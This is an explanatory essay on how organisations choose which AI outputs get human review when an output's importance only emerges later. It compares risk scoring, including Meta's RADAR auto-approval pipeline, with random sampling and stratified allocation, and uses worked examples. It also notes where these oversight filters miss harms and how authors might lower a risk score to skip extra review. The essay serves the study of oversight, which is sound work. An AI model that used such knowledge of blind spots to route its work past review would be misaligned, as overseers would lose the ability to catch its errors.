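# Allocating Human Review When the Importance of AI Outputs Is Known Only Later

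## The problem of choosing what to check

AI systems now produce code, analysis and decisions faster than people can read them with care, so an organisation that relies on these systems has to choose which outputs people will review and correct. An output is any unit of AI work that someone can review separately, such as a code change, a claim, a report or an action. The choice is difficult because the organisation often cannot tell how important an output is until other work depends on it, and by then a review may take more effort or come too late to prevent damage.

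In an invented example, a coding agent (an AI system that programs with little supervision) writes a twelve-line function that adds one month to a date. An internal calendar page uses it to show when a document is next due for an update. Given 31 January, the function computes 31 February, which overflows to 3 March. Nobody reads the code, and a calendar entry that is a few days off does little harm. Seven months later, a developer on the billing system needs to calculate when to charge each subscriber next and chooses the function because its name fits. Customers who sign up on 31 January now get no bill in February.

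When the agent wrote the function, nobody knew whether it was wrong or how much an error in it would matter. The bug was already there, and anyone who had tried the function on 31 January would have seen it. But even a very careful reading of the twelve lines would not have revealed how much the bug would matter, because that depended on a choice the billing developer made seven months later.

The separation requires a convention for what counts as an error. A function can be right for a calendar but wrong for billing, for instance because it ignores time zones. The simplest convention is to count an output as wrong only if it fails at the task it was written for, and to treat a later misuse as an error in the later work.

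Here, an output's criticality means how much harm an error in it would do, given everything that comes to depend on the output. Later work that depends on an output is downstream of it. The billing code is downstream of the date function, and it raised the function's criticality even though the function did not change.

### What a review is worth

The review budget is the number of outputs, or the hours of careful reading, that people can give in a period. To spend it well they need some measure of what each review buys. Review value is the harm a review is expected to prevent, divided by what the review costs:

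review value = (chance of error × harm if wrong × detection rate) ÷ cost of review

The detection rate is the share of errors in reviewed outputs that the reviewer finds. Because the terms are multiplied, one very small term can offset a large one. An error-filled script that someone runs once and deletes may not deserve an hour of review, while a payroll calculation that is almost certainly right may deserve several hours.

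Criticality enters the formula as harm if wrong, which is probably the term with the widest range. Error rates might differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, while the harm from the date bug grew from a puzzling calendar entry to a month of missing revenue. Harm is also the term people know least about when the output is new, so a reviewer deciding then has to average over the uses that might follow. The other terms also vary. The detection rate may fall as reviewers tire, and the cost of a review depends heavily on whether the reviewer already knows the surrounding work.

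The formula also assumes that the reviewer finds the error before it causes damage. If the billing run has already gone out, reviewing the date function can prevent only next month's losses.

### Too little review and late review

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, defines scalable oversight as the problem of developing ways to assess whether an AI's action is good, even when the AI is very capable. Discussions of the problem had tended to focus on actions too subtle for any human to understand. The post argues that a more central situation is one in which people could understand any single action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes so many that they do not have time to do this for all of them. The amount of human labour each action gets then matters most, because it determines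 how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. In an example from a reply to the post, an AI writes code to fix a bug, runs some tests and submits the change, and a person has to judge how good the change is and whether it does active harm.

The post acknowledges a limit to this argument. Some actions might be so subtle that checking one would use more than the project's whole budget, and for those, lacking the resources to check is in practice the same as being unable to check. The date function is far from that limit, because ten minutes would have been enough to check it.

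Oversight can then fall short because throughput is too low, meaning the budget covers too few verdicts at a given standard of quality, or because latency is too high, meaning the verdicts arrive too late. The post describes two problems caused by latency. Agents sit idle while they wait for someone to approve a risky action, and a model that learns from verdicts as it goes learns less well from old ones. The date function went into use without waiting for review, so the delay caused a different problem. With each month that passed without a review, more code could come to rely on the function.

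The remedies also differ. More reviewers or cheaper reviews raise throughput, but they do not guarantee that anyone reads the right output in time. A team with enough people to read everything within a year could still reach the date function after the February bills. Conversely, a team that reads 5% of its outputs within the hour has very low latency on those but leaves the rest unread. The problems do occur together when reviewers work through a queue, because the wait keeps growing whenever work arrives faster than they can clear it. *Queue & AI* (2026) sketches how this might look in a software company, where a first report shows more code and more features, and another six months later shows longer review queues, more incidents and senior engineers busy repairing code that had looked fine.

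### How short of time reviewers are

The 2024 post was about the future. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer or agent submits for approval before it is added to the main codebase. Software offers an unusually good record of what happens to review when AI speeds up production, because the platforms log when each pull request opens, who comments on it and when it is approved and merged.

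*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses such records from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments. Chen and Stratton have revised the paper several times, and *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the results of the 14 November 2026 version. That version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with about 445 million logged events from their work between the start of 2021 and August 2026.

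The design is a staggered difference-in-differences. If one firm adopts coding agents in March and a similar firm waits until September, the change at the early adopter between those dates minus the change at the late one estimates the effect of adoption, and industry-wide trends cancel out. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by arguing that firms take very different lengths of time to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast they are growing. A firm that changes its review rules in the same month as it adopts agents would still confound the estimate.

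After adoption, lines of code rose 44% and pull requests 35.7%. Finished work, measured by issues resolved in the task tracker Jira, rose only 13.7%, an effect that Chen and Stratton call borderline. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to get from submission to approval. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the active review took 58.5% longer. Firms shifted labour from coding to review, spending an estimated 22.7% less on coding and 43.4% more on review.

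More volume on its own would explain the longer wait for a reviewer, but not why reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Reviewers with more to read would, if anything, comment less, so each draft may also be worse. The August version of the study, on a different sample of 718 firms, supports this. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that in this version the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly. So the extra comments do not seem to come from bigger changes.

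Worse drafts are the natural explanation for the review load, but stricter reviewers would produce the same data. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, after such code had caused outages. Their model allows AI to affect both the amount of code and its quality, but the data do not measure how much each contributes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers evidence that agents don't simply write worse code. It compares pull requests from agents and people in popular code repositories, and finds that the agents' changes contained suspicious security patterns no more often and needed no more follow-up work per line. Agents differed from each other much more than they differed from people. Some of this may reflect the tasks, since people may give agents small, well-specified jobs. Code that has passed review can also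 hold up well even if the first draft was poor. I think volume accounts for part of the load and drafts that need more repair probably account for another part, but nobody has yet established the proportions.

Another dataset supports the broader finding that extra code is held up before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, had cumulatively raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. They attribute the smaller increases in projects and releases to human bottlenecks, including review.

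Bug reports per developer did not change significantly at the firms in the November study. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review is under heavy load but still working, though Woodruff also cautions that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages. Bug reports can also miss errors whose importance shows late, because people report only the bugs they run into. The date function would have produced no report in its first seven months, or at most a complaint about the calendar.

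Some organisations have merged more code without review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites figures from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, which compared the periods of lowest and highest AI adoption within each organisation, across 22,000 developers. Faros reported that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review, and that median time in review rose by 441.5%. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed, so the more modest delays in Chen and Stratton's study deserve more weight. Still, their averages are compatible with some teams skipping review altogether. Other projects limit review by contributor. Ghostty, a terminal emulator, automatically closes pull requests from anyone whom a maintainer has not vouched for.

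Hiring is only a partial solution. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and newcomers take time to learn it. The incentive to cut corners is also large. Chen and Stratton simulate software output up to 2031 and find that it rises 57.8% if review continues at its current pace, but 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. As Woodruff points out, a manager can reduce approval times by making changes easier to understand or by approving more of them unread, and a dashboard would show the same improvement either way.

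### An example with fixed numbers

None of these studies records whether reviewers spent their time on the changes that turned out to matter. We can use a small example with invented figures to compare ways of choosing what to check.

In one week, AI systems produce 1,000 outputs, and people can review 50 of them. Five per cent of outputs contain an error. Twenty of the 1,000 will prove critical, but nobody knows which ones when they appear. An error causes 100 units of harm in a critical output and 1 unit in any other. Careful review finds 80% of the errors in the outputs checked, and every review takes the same effort. For simplicity, the example assumes that critical outputs are as likely as others to contain an error, and that reviewers find errors in time to prevent all the harm they would cause.

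| | Critical outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the week | 20 | 980 |
| Expected errors | 1 | 49 |
| Harm per error | 100 | 1 |
| Expected harm without review | 100 | 49 |
| Expected harm one review prevents | 4 | 0.04 |

Without any review, expected harm is 100 + 49 = 149 units, two thirds of it from the 2% of outputs that are critical. The last row follows from the formula. Reviewing a critical output prevents 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 units on average, a hundred times as much as reviewing any other output.

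Suppose someone knew in advance which outputs would prove critical, but not which contained errors. They would review all 20 critical outputs and use the remaining 30 reviews on others, preventing 20 × 4 + 30 × 0.04 = 81.2 units of harm. This perfect-foresight figure is the most that any method can prevent in the example by knowing importance alone. Of the remaining 67.8 units, 20 come from errors that reviewers miss in critical outputs and 47.8 from the other outputs, nearly all of which go unreviewed. Reviews are needed to find the errors, but someone who already knew where they were, as well as which outputs were critical, could prevent about 119 units.

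The number of critical errors in a week can differ considerably from the average by chance. If errors occur independently, about 36% of weeks contain no critical error, so a team could review the wrong outputs for several weeks without any evidence that it was doing so.

There are five main views on how to spend the 50 reviews:

- Score every output for risk as soon as it appears, and review those with the highest scores.
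- Review a random share of everything, so that the choice does not rest on anyone's guess about importance.
- Leave an output unread until something is about to depend on it, and review it then.
- Let the model that did the work ask for a human reviewer when it judges that one is needed.
- Have other models read everything first, and give people the outputs that those models flag.

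## First view: review the outputs that score as riskiest

A team that records its past failures can use them to predict new ones. For example, changes that cause outages are more likely than other changes to touch files that have failed before or to span many files. A model can use such patterns to give each output a risk score as soon as it appears, which estimates how likely the output is to cause harm. On the first view, reviewers should start with the highest score and work down until the review budget runs out.

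The score doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. A random 5% of outputs will contain 5% of the harmful ones on average. If the 5% that score as riskiest contain 10% of the harmful ones, reviewers who read those instead will find twice as many in the same time.

In software, this method is called just-in-time defect prediction. *Raise or Check?* (2026) describes it as predicting, when a programmer commits a change, whether that change is likely to introduce a defect. The usual inputs are how many files the change touches, how many lines it adds and deletes, whether it fixes an earlier defect, and how experienced its author is.

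### How far scores beat chance

Some of the largest tests come from Meta. During holidays and other sensitive periods, Meta used to hold back changes to any code that in-house experts had listed as important. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) replayed past changes to see what other methods would have caught. The experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and 38% of those that caused outages, only somewhat better than chance. A model that scored each file would have caught 56% of the outage-causing changes while holding back the same number overall, and a model that scored each change as a whole would have caught 60.8%.

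Meta then used the change-level model in its winter 2023 freeze, holding back 16% of changes. Outages fell by 52% from the previous winter, even though 42% more changes went in. The fall is weak evidence about the model itself, because the two winters also differed in other ways.

The successor to this model is the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change). Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several versions on 181,052 changes from the summer of 2023, using only earlier changes for training. The test set contained 305 severe incidents. One version was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that weighs about a dozen features, such as whether a file had been involved in an earlier incident and whether it belonged to a highly critical service. Another was a language model fine-tuned on past changes labeled by whether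 they had caused an incident.

| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by chance | Regression | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning on Meta's past incidents, the same language model did worse than the regression at every level, so its general training on code was not enough to beat the regression.

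*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes to live systems lead to an incident report. A model trained for the task flagged 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with six labelled examples in its prompt, flagged almost as many of the risky changes, but only 15.7% of its flags were correct. Models have improved a lot since Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now. The trained model's figures are also probably too high, because the test let it learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting, which no working system can do. The figures are also based on only 149 risky changes.

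When incidents are rare, reviewers who follow even a good risk score will mostly read harmless changes. In Meta's test, someone who read the tenth of changes that scored as riskiest would have read about 140 for every one that caused an incident, compared with nearly 600 if they had picked changes at random.

All these models need data on which past changes caused trouble. At Meta, experts trace each incident to its cause by hand. Most research relies on an algorithm called SZZ, which, as *KG-Commit* (2026) explains, starts from a bug fix and works back to the changes that probably introduced the bug. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that SZZ may instead identify a change that merely edited code that was already vulnerable. *KG-Commit* also cites research showing that the kinds of change that introduce bugs shift over time, so a model becomes outdated. Coding agents will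 probably make this worse, since "author's experience" has no obvious meaning when the author is an agent.

### How RADAR works

Meta has since used the score to decide which changes nobody needs to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing review load that led to this. Over a year, the lines of code in each change that a person added to the main codebase rose by 105.9%. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

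Their system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), approves low-risk changes automatically and leaves the rest to people. A change from an AI agent or another automated tool goes through six steps:

1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Some tools make the same mechanical edit everywhere without using a language model, and Meta can approve such a tool once and let its changes skip the risk score and model review. An agent working from a stored prompt qualifies only if that prompt has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and few of its changes have met with rejection or reversal. Each prompt also has a daily limit.
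2. Static rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and any change that needs additional reviews.
3. The Diff Risk Score has to fall below a threshold. By default the safest 20% of changes pass, or the safest 50% if the stored prompt has a strong record.
4. A language model reads the change and sorts its parts into safe categories, such as the removal of unused code, and risk signals, such as logic errors. It has to report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person.
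5. Deterministic validation checks follow, which do not depend on a model's judgement.
6. The change waits for a set period before it lands, and during that time a person can still reject it.

For changes that people write, the default threshold is much stricter, and only the safest 5% pass. Whoever wrote a passing change can land it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets further criteria, it needs no human review.

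Meta tunes the score to catch as many incident-causing changes as it can for a given share of changes flagged. Adams and colleagues illustrate this target with a hypothetical example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In the 2024 study, the best result from flagging 10% was 42.3%.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed more than 331,000 of them. Engineers undid the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. By November 2026 the approach had spread beyond Meta. An AI reviewer can now approve changes by the maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, through an open version of RADAR called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Anthropic's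 Claude Code team also uses risk to decide when a person must approve a change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

### Why a fiftieth of the incident rate proves little

RADAR picks changes that already look harmless, so they would have caused fewer incidents no matter who reviewed them. These figures therefore don't show that Meta can safely skip human review for the changes RADAR approves.

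The 2024 test gives an idea of how large this effect is. The half of changes that the fine-tuned model ranked as riskier contained 88.5% of the incidents, so the safer half had about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate, even though Meta's normal process put changes in both halves through human review. RADAR also filters by source, subject and content, which should widen the gap. If human review would have brought the incident rate of the changes that pass these filters down to a hundredth of the rate elsewhere, and skipping review doubled it, Meta would still have observed only a fiftieth of the rate elsewhere.

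Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "not a causal estimate". They also say in a footnote that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That is more direct evidence, but it rests on the hindsight judgements of the company's own experts. A better test would be to take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the incidents that follow in each half.

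The figures also combine several filters, so they are weak evidence about the score itself. One organisation within Meta has set its threshold so loosely that automated changes effectively bypass the score, and it relies on the model review instead.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5%. Meta gave about half of them an extra reviewer and a warning that the author could override. In that group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers left 6% more comments, and 9.56% more changes had a final version below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to landing rose by only 0.45%.

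So extra scrutiny changes what authors do and takes little extra time. But the trial did not measure incidents. Authors could also see the score and avoid the extra approval by getting it below the threshold, so some may have made edits that lowered the score without making the change safer.

Total incidents can also rise even when the incident rate per change is low. Reuters obtained internal Meta documents for *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), code changes at Meta rose by 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%. If these figures cover the same period, incidents per change fell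 by more than half although the total rose. The summary does not link the increase in incidents to RADAR.

### When the likeliest error is not the best one to review

A more accurate score would not solve every problem with the first view, because review value depends on more than the chance of an error. It also depends on the effort a review takes, which defect prediction has long taken into account. *KG-Commit* notes that researchers often rank changes by the likelihood of a defect per unit of inspection effort. The Diff Risk Score partly accounts for harm, because Meta trains it on severe incidents rather than on every bug. But it treats all severe incidents alike, and it does not predict whether a reviewer would spot the fault.

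Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a fuller ranking:

priority = r × c × h ÷ q

Here r is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, h is how severe the error would be, c is how far the available evidence lets a reviewer correct the error, and q is the cost of the review. The term c has roughly the same role as the detection rate in the formula for review value, but a reviewer can detect an error without having the evidence to correct it.

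Park and colleagues' benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half are correct, and half contain errors they introduced deliberately, such as an altered number, an overstated scope or a wrong conclusion. The budget allows review of 20% of the answers, or 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by r × c × h ÷ q. However, the evidence could correct only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by the fuller ranking. After review, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the fuller one.

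Despite this gain, the severity-weighted share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668. This happened because the fuller ranking multiplies severity by correctability. An altered number has a severity of 1 and a correctability of 1, for a product of 1. A wrong conclusion has a severity of 3 but a correctability of only 0.2, for a product of 0.6. At equal risk, the altered number therefore ranks higher, although the wrong conclusion is three times as severe. In one run that Park and colleagues break down by error type, the fuller ranking sent reviewers 93% of the altered numbers and none of the overstated claims.

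Whether that trade is sensible depends on what reviewers can do. The benchmark gives credit only when a fixed rule can restore the right answer from the evidence. A human reviewer who sees that a conclusion is wrong can withdraw it without knowing the right one, just as a code reviewer can reject a change without rewriting it. When reviewers can do this, severity should get more weight relative to correctability. The result also depends on the values that Park and colleagues chose. The advantage disappeared when they raised both components of correctability by 0.2.

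When an output's importance becomes clear only later, the weakest part of the formula is h, the harm term. Park and colleagues assigned severity by type of error and did not observe any harm, so an altered number counts as 1 whether it appears in a footnote or sets the interest rate on a loan. The formula correctly includes harm in the ranking, but someone still has to estimate that harm before anyone knows how people will use the output.

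### Harms that the record rarely contains

A score learned from past judgements can also miss a whole category of problem. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied how to divide human attention within a single piece of work. They split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and ethics. A language model assesses all ten, and a selection rule then decides which few to send to a person. In its simplest form, the rule gives each aspect this value:

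value of asking = β² × V

V is how much human judgements of the aspect vary across papers in ways the model's assessment does not predict. β is how strongly the unpredicted part of those judgements affects a paper's final score. Asking a person is worthwhile when the model cannot predict the answer and the answer affects the final score.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With human input on three aspects, they predicted a paper's average reviewer score almost as well as with input on all ten, to within 0.013 points on a ten-point scale. The simpler strategy of asking for input where the model and a person seemed most likely to disagree did noticeably worse. Another language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so the accuracy would probably be lower with reviewers answering live.

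The rule always picked the same three aspects for human review: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. It never picked ethics. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the recorded human judgement on ethics was nearly the same for every paper. V was therefore close to zero, and so was the value of asking a person, no matter how serious an ethical problem might be in the rare paper that had one.

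Tan and colleagues recommend choosing in advance certain aspects, such as ethics, safety and privacy, that people will always assess, whatever the rule selects. In their tests, always having people assess ethics required one extra question per paper and hardly affected accuracy. They also suggest having people fully review a random share of papers, which would supply new training data as well. RADAR's static rules similarly prevent automatic approval of code covered by financial-reporting law, however low its risk score.

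A score can also miss harm from outside the kind of output it covers. Code changes cause more of Meta's incidents than any other single source, but Meta (2025) names configuration changes as another large category. The company has had to develop separate models for those, which were at an earlier stage than the score for code.

### The risk score in the example

In the example with 1,000 outputs and 50 reviews, suppose a risk score puts 8 of the 20 critical outputs in its top 50. Reviewing those 8 prevents 8 × 4 = 32 units of harm, and the other 42 reviews prevent 42 × 0.04 ≈ 1.7, for a total of about 33.7.

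| Way of choosing the 50 outputs | Critical outputs reviewed | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, on average | 1 | 6.0 |
| A score that finds 26.2% of critical outputs | 5.2 | 22.8 |
| A score that finds 40% of critical outputs | 8 | 33.7 |
| Perfect foresight of importance | 20 | 81.2 |

The 26.2% comes from Meta's fine-tuned model when it flagged 5% of changes, so a score that finds 40% would be well ahead of that published result. The comparison is loose because Meta counted changes that caused incidents, while the example counts critical outputs whether or not they contain an error. Still, either score prevents several times as much harm as choosing outputs at random. With the better score, 115 units of harm remain, including 60 from the 12 critical outputs it ranked too low.

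A score that predicted errors but not importance would match 33.7 units only if about 14 of its top 50 outputs contained an error, compared with 2.5 expected by chance.

The score would probably have ranked the date function too low, because the function was short, served only an internal page and had no history of incidents. The later billing change might well have scored high, because it touched a critical service. But its reviewer would have seen only a call to an existing, suitably named function, and would have had to open that function to find the bug.

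## Second view: check a random share of everything

If reviewers picked 50 of every 1,000 outputs at random, the date function would have a 5% chance of review. That chance is small, but it is the same for every output and doesn't depend on anyone predicting that the function will later determine when customers pay. On the second view, an organisation that cannot trust its guesses about importance should not use them to choose what to review.

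Checking a random sample doesn't require a model of what goes wrong, so it still works with a new coding agent or a new kind of task. It also measures the true error rate, because chance alone determines which outputs people read. A team that reads only high-scoring outputs learns how often those are wrong and very little about the rest. Reviewers of a random sample also come across kinds of error that nobody thought to include in a score. And since no author, team or type of file is exempt, nobody can escape review by learning what the score leaves out.

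Tax audits show how much a targeted programme can miss. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared targeted audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, with about 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014. In the random audits, the share of people who misreported their tax rose with income, and the misreported amounts were largest among the highest earners. Yet in the later years the IRS audited people on fairly low incomes more often than most people who earned more. The targeted audits could not have revealed this mismatch on their own, because they mainly covered people the IRS already had some reason to check.

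### What fifty reviews can establish

Suppose reviewers read 50 random outputs and find no errors. If 6% of all outputs contained an error, the chance of 50 clean reviews would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 6%, if reviewers notice every error they read. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean reviews. It hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so 50 clean reviews give about the same limit for a thousand outputs as for a million.

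Finding one particular bad output is much harder. The chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of outputs that people read, so a 95% chance requires reviewing 950 of every 1,000 outputs. Even then, reviewers who catch 80% of errors would find this one only 76% of the time.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a kind of audit in which researchers at AI companies have to explain, without AI help, work that they are responsible for. They want some of these audits to be random, and they calculate how many it takes to find at least one failure:

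| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

So a modest sample will quickly detect a widespread problem, which is Bodkin and colleagues' main concern. For rarer failures, they advise auditors to use signs of risk as well. In the example with 1,000 outputs, critical errors are far rarer than anything in the table, at one output in 1,000 on average. By the same calculation, reviewers would need to check about 2,300 outputs to have a 90% chance of drawing one, which would take the whole review budget for 46 weeks.

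Fifty random reviews therefore prevent only about 6 units of harm on average, compared with 33.7 for the better of the two risk scores. With an 80% detection rate, random review would catch a critical error about once every 25 weeks. Random review is a very weak way to catch rare, harmful errors, so the case for it has to rest mainly on what people learn from the sample and how the prospect of a check changes behaviour.

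### What a clean sample says about the whole

Manufacturers have long used samples to decide what to do with a whole batch. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks some items at random and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise the inspector rejects the batch or checks every item in it. In 1944, Dodge and Romig published standard tables for choosing the sample size.

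Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on the error rate and on how much time checks and missed errors take up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which looking up one line of a draft takes 3 minutes and missing an error loses 10 hours. Under those conditions, checking every line is worthwhile if the error rate is above 4.5%. The AI reviewers in the test almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching near that rate, although a single lookup would have done slightly better at some error rates. They were told the error rate, but a real team would need something like a random sample to estimate it.

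*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines how far people should trust a long document after checking part of it. In the paper's model, a document of n claims is either entirely reliable or contains f false or unsupported claims. A reviewer checks b claims at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. An unreliable document passes only if the reviewer checks none of the f false or unsupported claims.

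Take a document with 10 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who checks 5 at random. The chance that the first false claim goes unchecked is 5/10. If it does, 4 of the other 9 claims also go unchecked, so the chance for the second is 4/9. The document therefore passes with neither false claim checked 5/10 × 4/9 = 22% of the time. With 80 claims, still 2 false and 5 checked, the chance is 75/80 × 74/79 = 88%.

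In general, the chance that a bad document passes is

q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If a share p of documents are reliable to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a document is reliable once it has passed, which Bańka and Chudziak call the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP):

PVP = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

The table assumes that half of all documents are reliable and that each bad one contains two false claims.

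| Claims in the document | Chance that a bad document passes, with 5 checks | PVP with 5 checks | Checks needed for a PVP of 0.8 | Checks needed for a PVP of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

For the longer document, five successful checks raise the probability that it is reliable from 50% to only 53%. But the share of all documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%, so a manager who tracks the pass rate would think quality had improved.

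The required PVP depends on the stakes. If accepting a good document gains V and accepting a bad one loses L, accepting is worthwhile when the PVP is at least L ÷ (V + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, the PVP must be at least 0.9, which takes 53 checks on the longer document.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on documents they assembled from fact-checking datasets, with a checker that never made a mistake. This tests the arithmetic more than it tests real AI reports. When a fifth of the claims were false regardless of document length, they found that the PVP fell much less, from 0.82 to 0.76. The problem is therefore worst for long documents that are nearly all correct, which readers are also most inclined to trust.

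The same reasoning applies to a week of outputs. Suppose half of all weeks contain exactly one critical error and the rest contain none. If reviewers read a random 50 of a week's 1,000 outputs and find no critical error, the probability that the week has none rises from 50% to about 51%.

### Giving some outputs a higher chance

A sample can be random without giving every output the same chance of being checked. In stratified sampling, a team divides the outputs into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's results by its size. This can make an estimate more precise, but dividing the checks poorly among the groups makes it less precise.

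Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 checks split equally among the groups, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When checks were split in proportion to group size, the error was 2.46 points. By the standard formula, 200 checks without grouping would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not grouping. The method did not require the model's stated confidence to be accurate, since it only determined the groups.

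The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the most precise division in 1934. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use a version of Neyman's rule for a firm that wants human checks on many kinds of AI estimate:

checks for a group ∝ √(w × A ÷ c)

Here w is the group's importance, A is how much the human answers still vary after the firm makes the best use of the AI's prediction, and c is the cost of a check. The square root comes from diminishing returns. After n checks, the group contributes w × A ÷ n to the total error the firm wants to minimise, so one more check reduces the total by about w × A ÷ n². The firm has divided its budget well when the last check in every group reduces the total error by the same amount per unit of cost. If one group has an A of 4 and another an A of 1, with equal importance and cost, the first should get twice as many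 checks.

A is usually unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it as the human answers come in. It matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations and up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. But the method takes w as given. A firm might set w from the profit that depends on each estimate, but nobody knows how important a new AI output is. If a team gave billing code a weight of 100 and internal pages a weight of 1, the rule would assign ten times as many checks to billing, other things being equal. The date function would then be in the wrong group.

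Neyman's rule is also designed to measure errors, which can conflict with catching them. In a group where every output is wrong, the results do not vary, so A is zero and the rule assigns no further checks, even though every review there could find an error.

Financial auditors can often judge an entry's importance from its recorded amount. In monetary-unit sampling, they treat each dollar in the accounts as a separate item, draw dollars at random and check the invoices those dollars belong to. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be checked as a $100 one. The method suits cases where a larger recorded amount means a larger possible overstatement.

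If every output in the example carried a label with the harm an error in it would do, 100 or 1, the labels would add up to 2,980. With 50 reviews, an auditor would draw about one unit of harm in every 60. Each critical output accounts for 100 units, so all 20 would be certain to be selected, leaving 30 reviews for the others. This would prevent 81.2 units of harm, the same as perfect foresight of importance. Without the labels, every output counts the same, and the method becomes simple random sampling, which prevents 6. Not knowing the values therefore lets through about 75 more units of harm.

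Monetary-unit sampling is also poor at finding understated amounts, because it seldom selects an invoice recorded at a fraction of its true value. The date function posed a similar problem, since anyone valuing it when it was new would have put its value close to zero.

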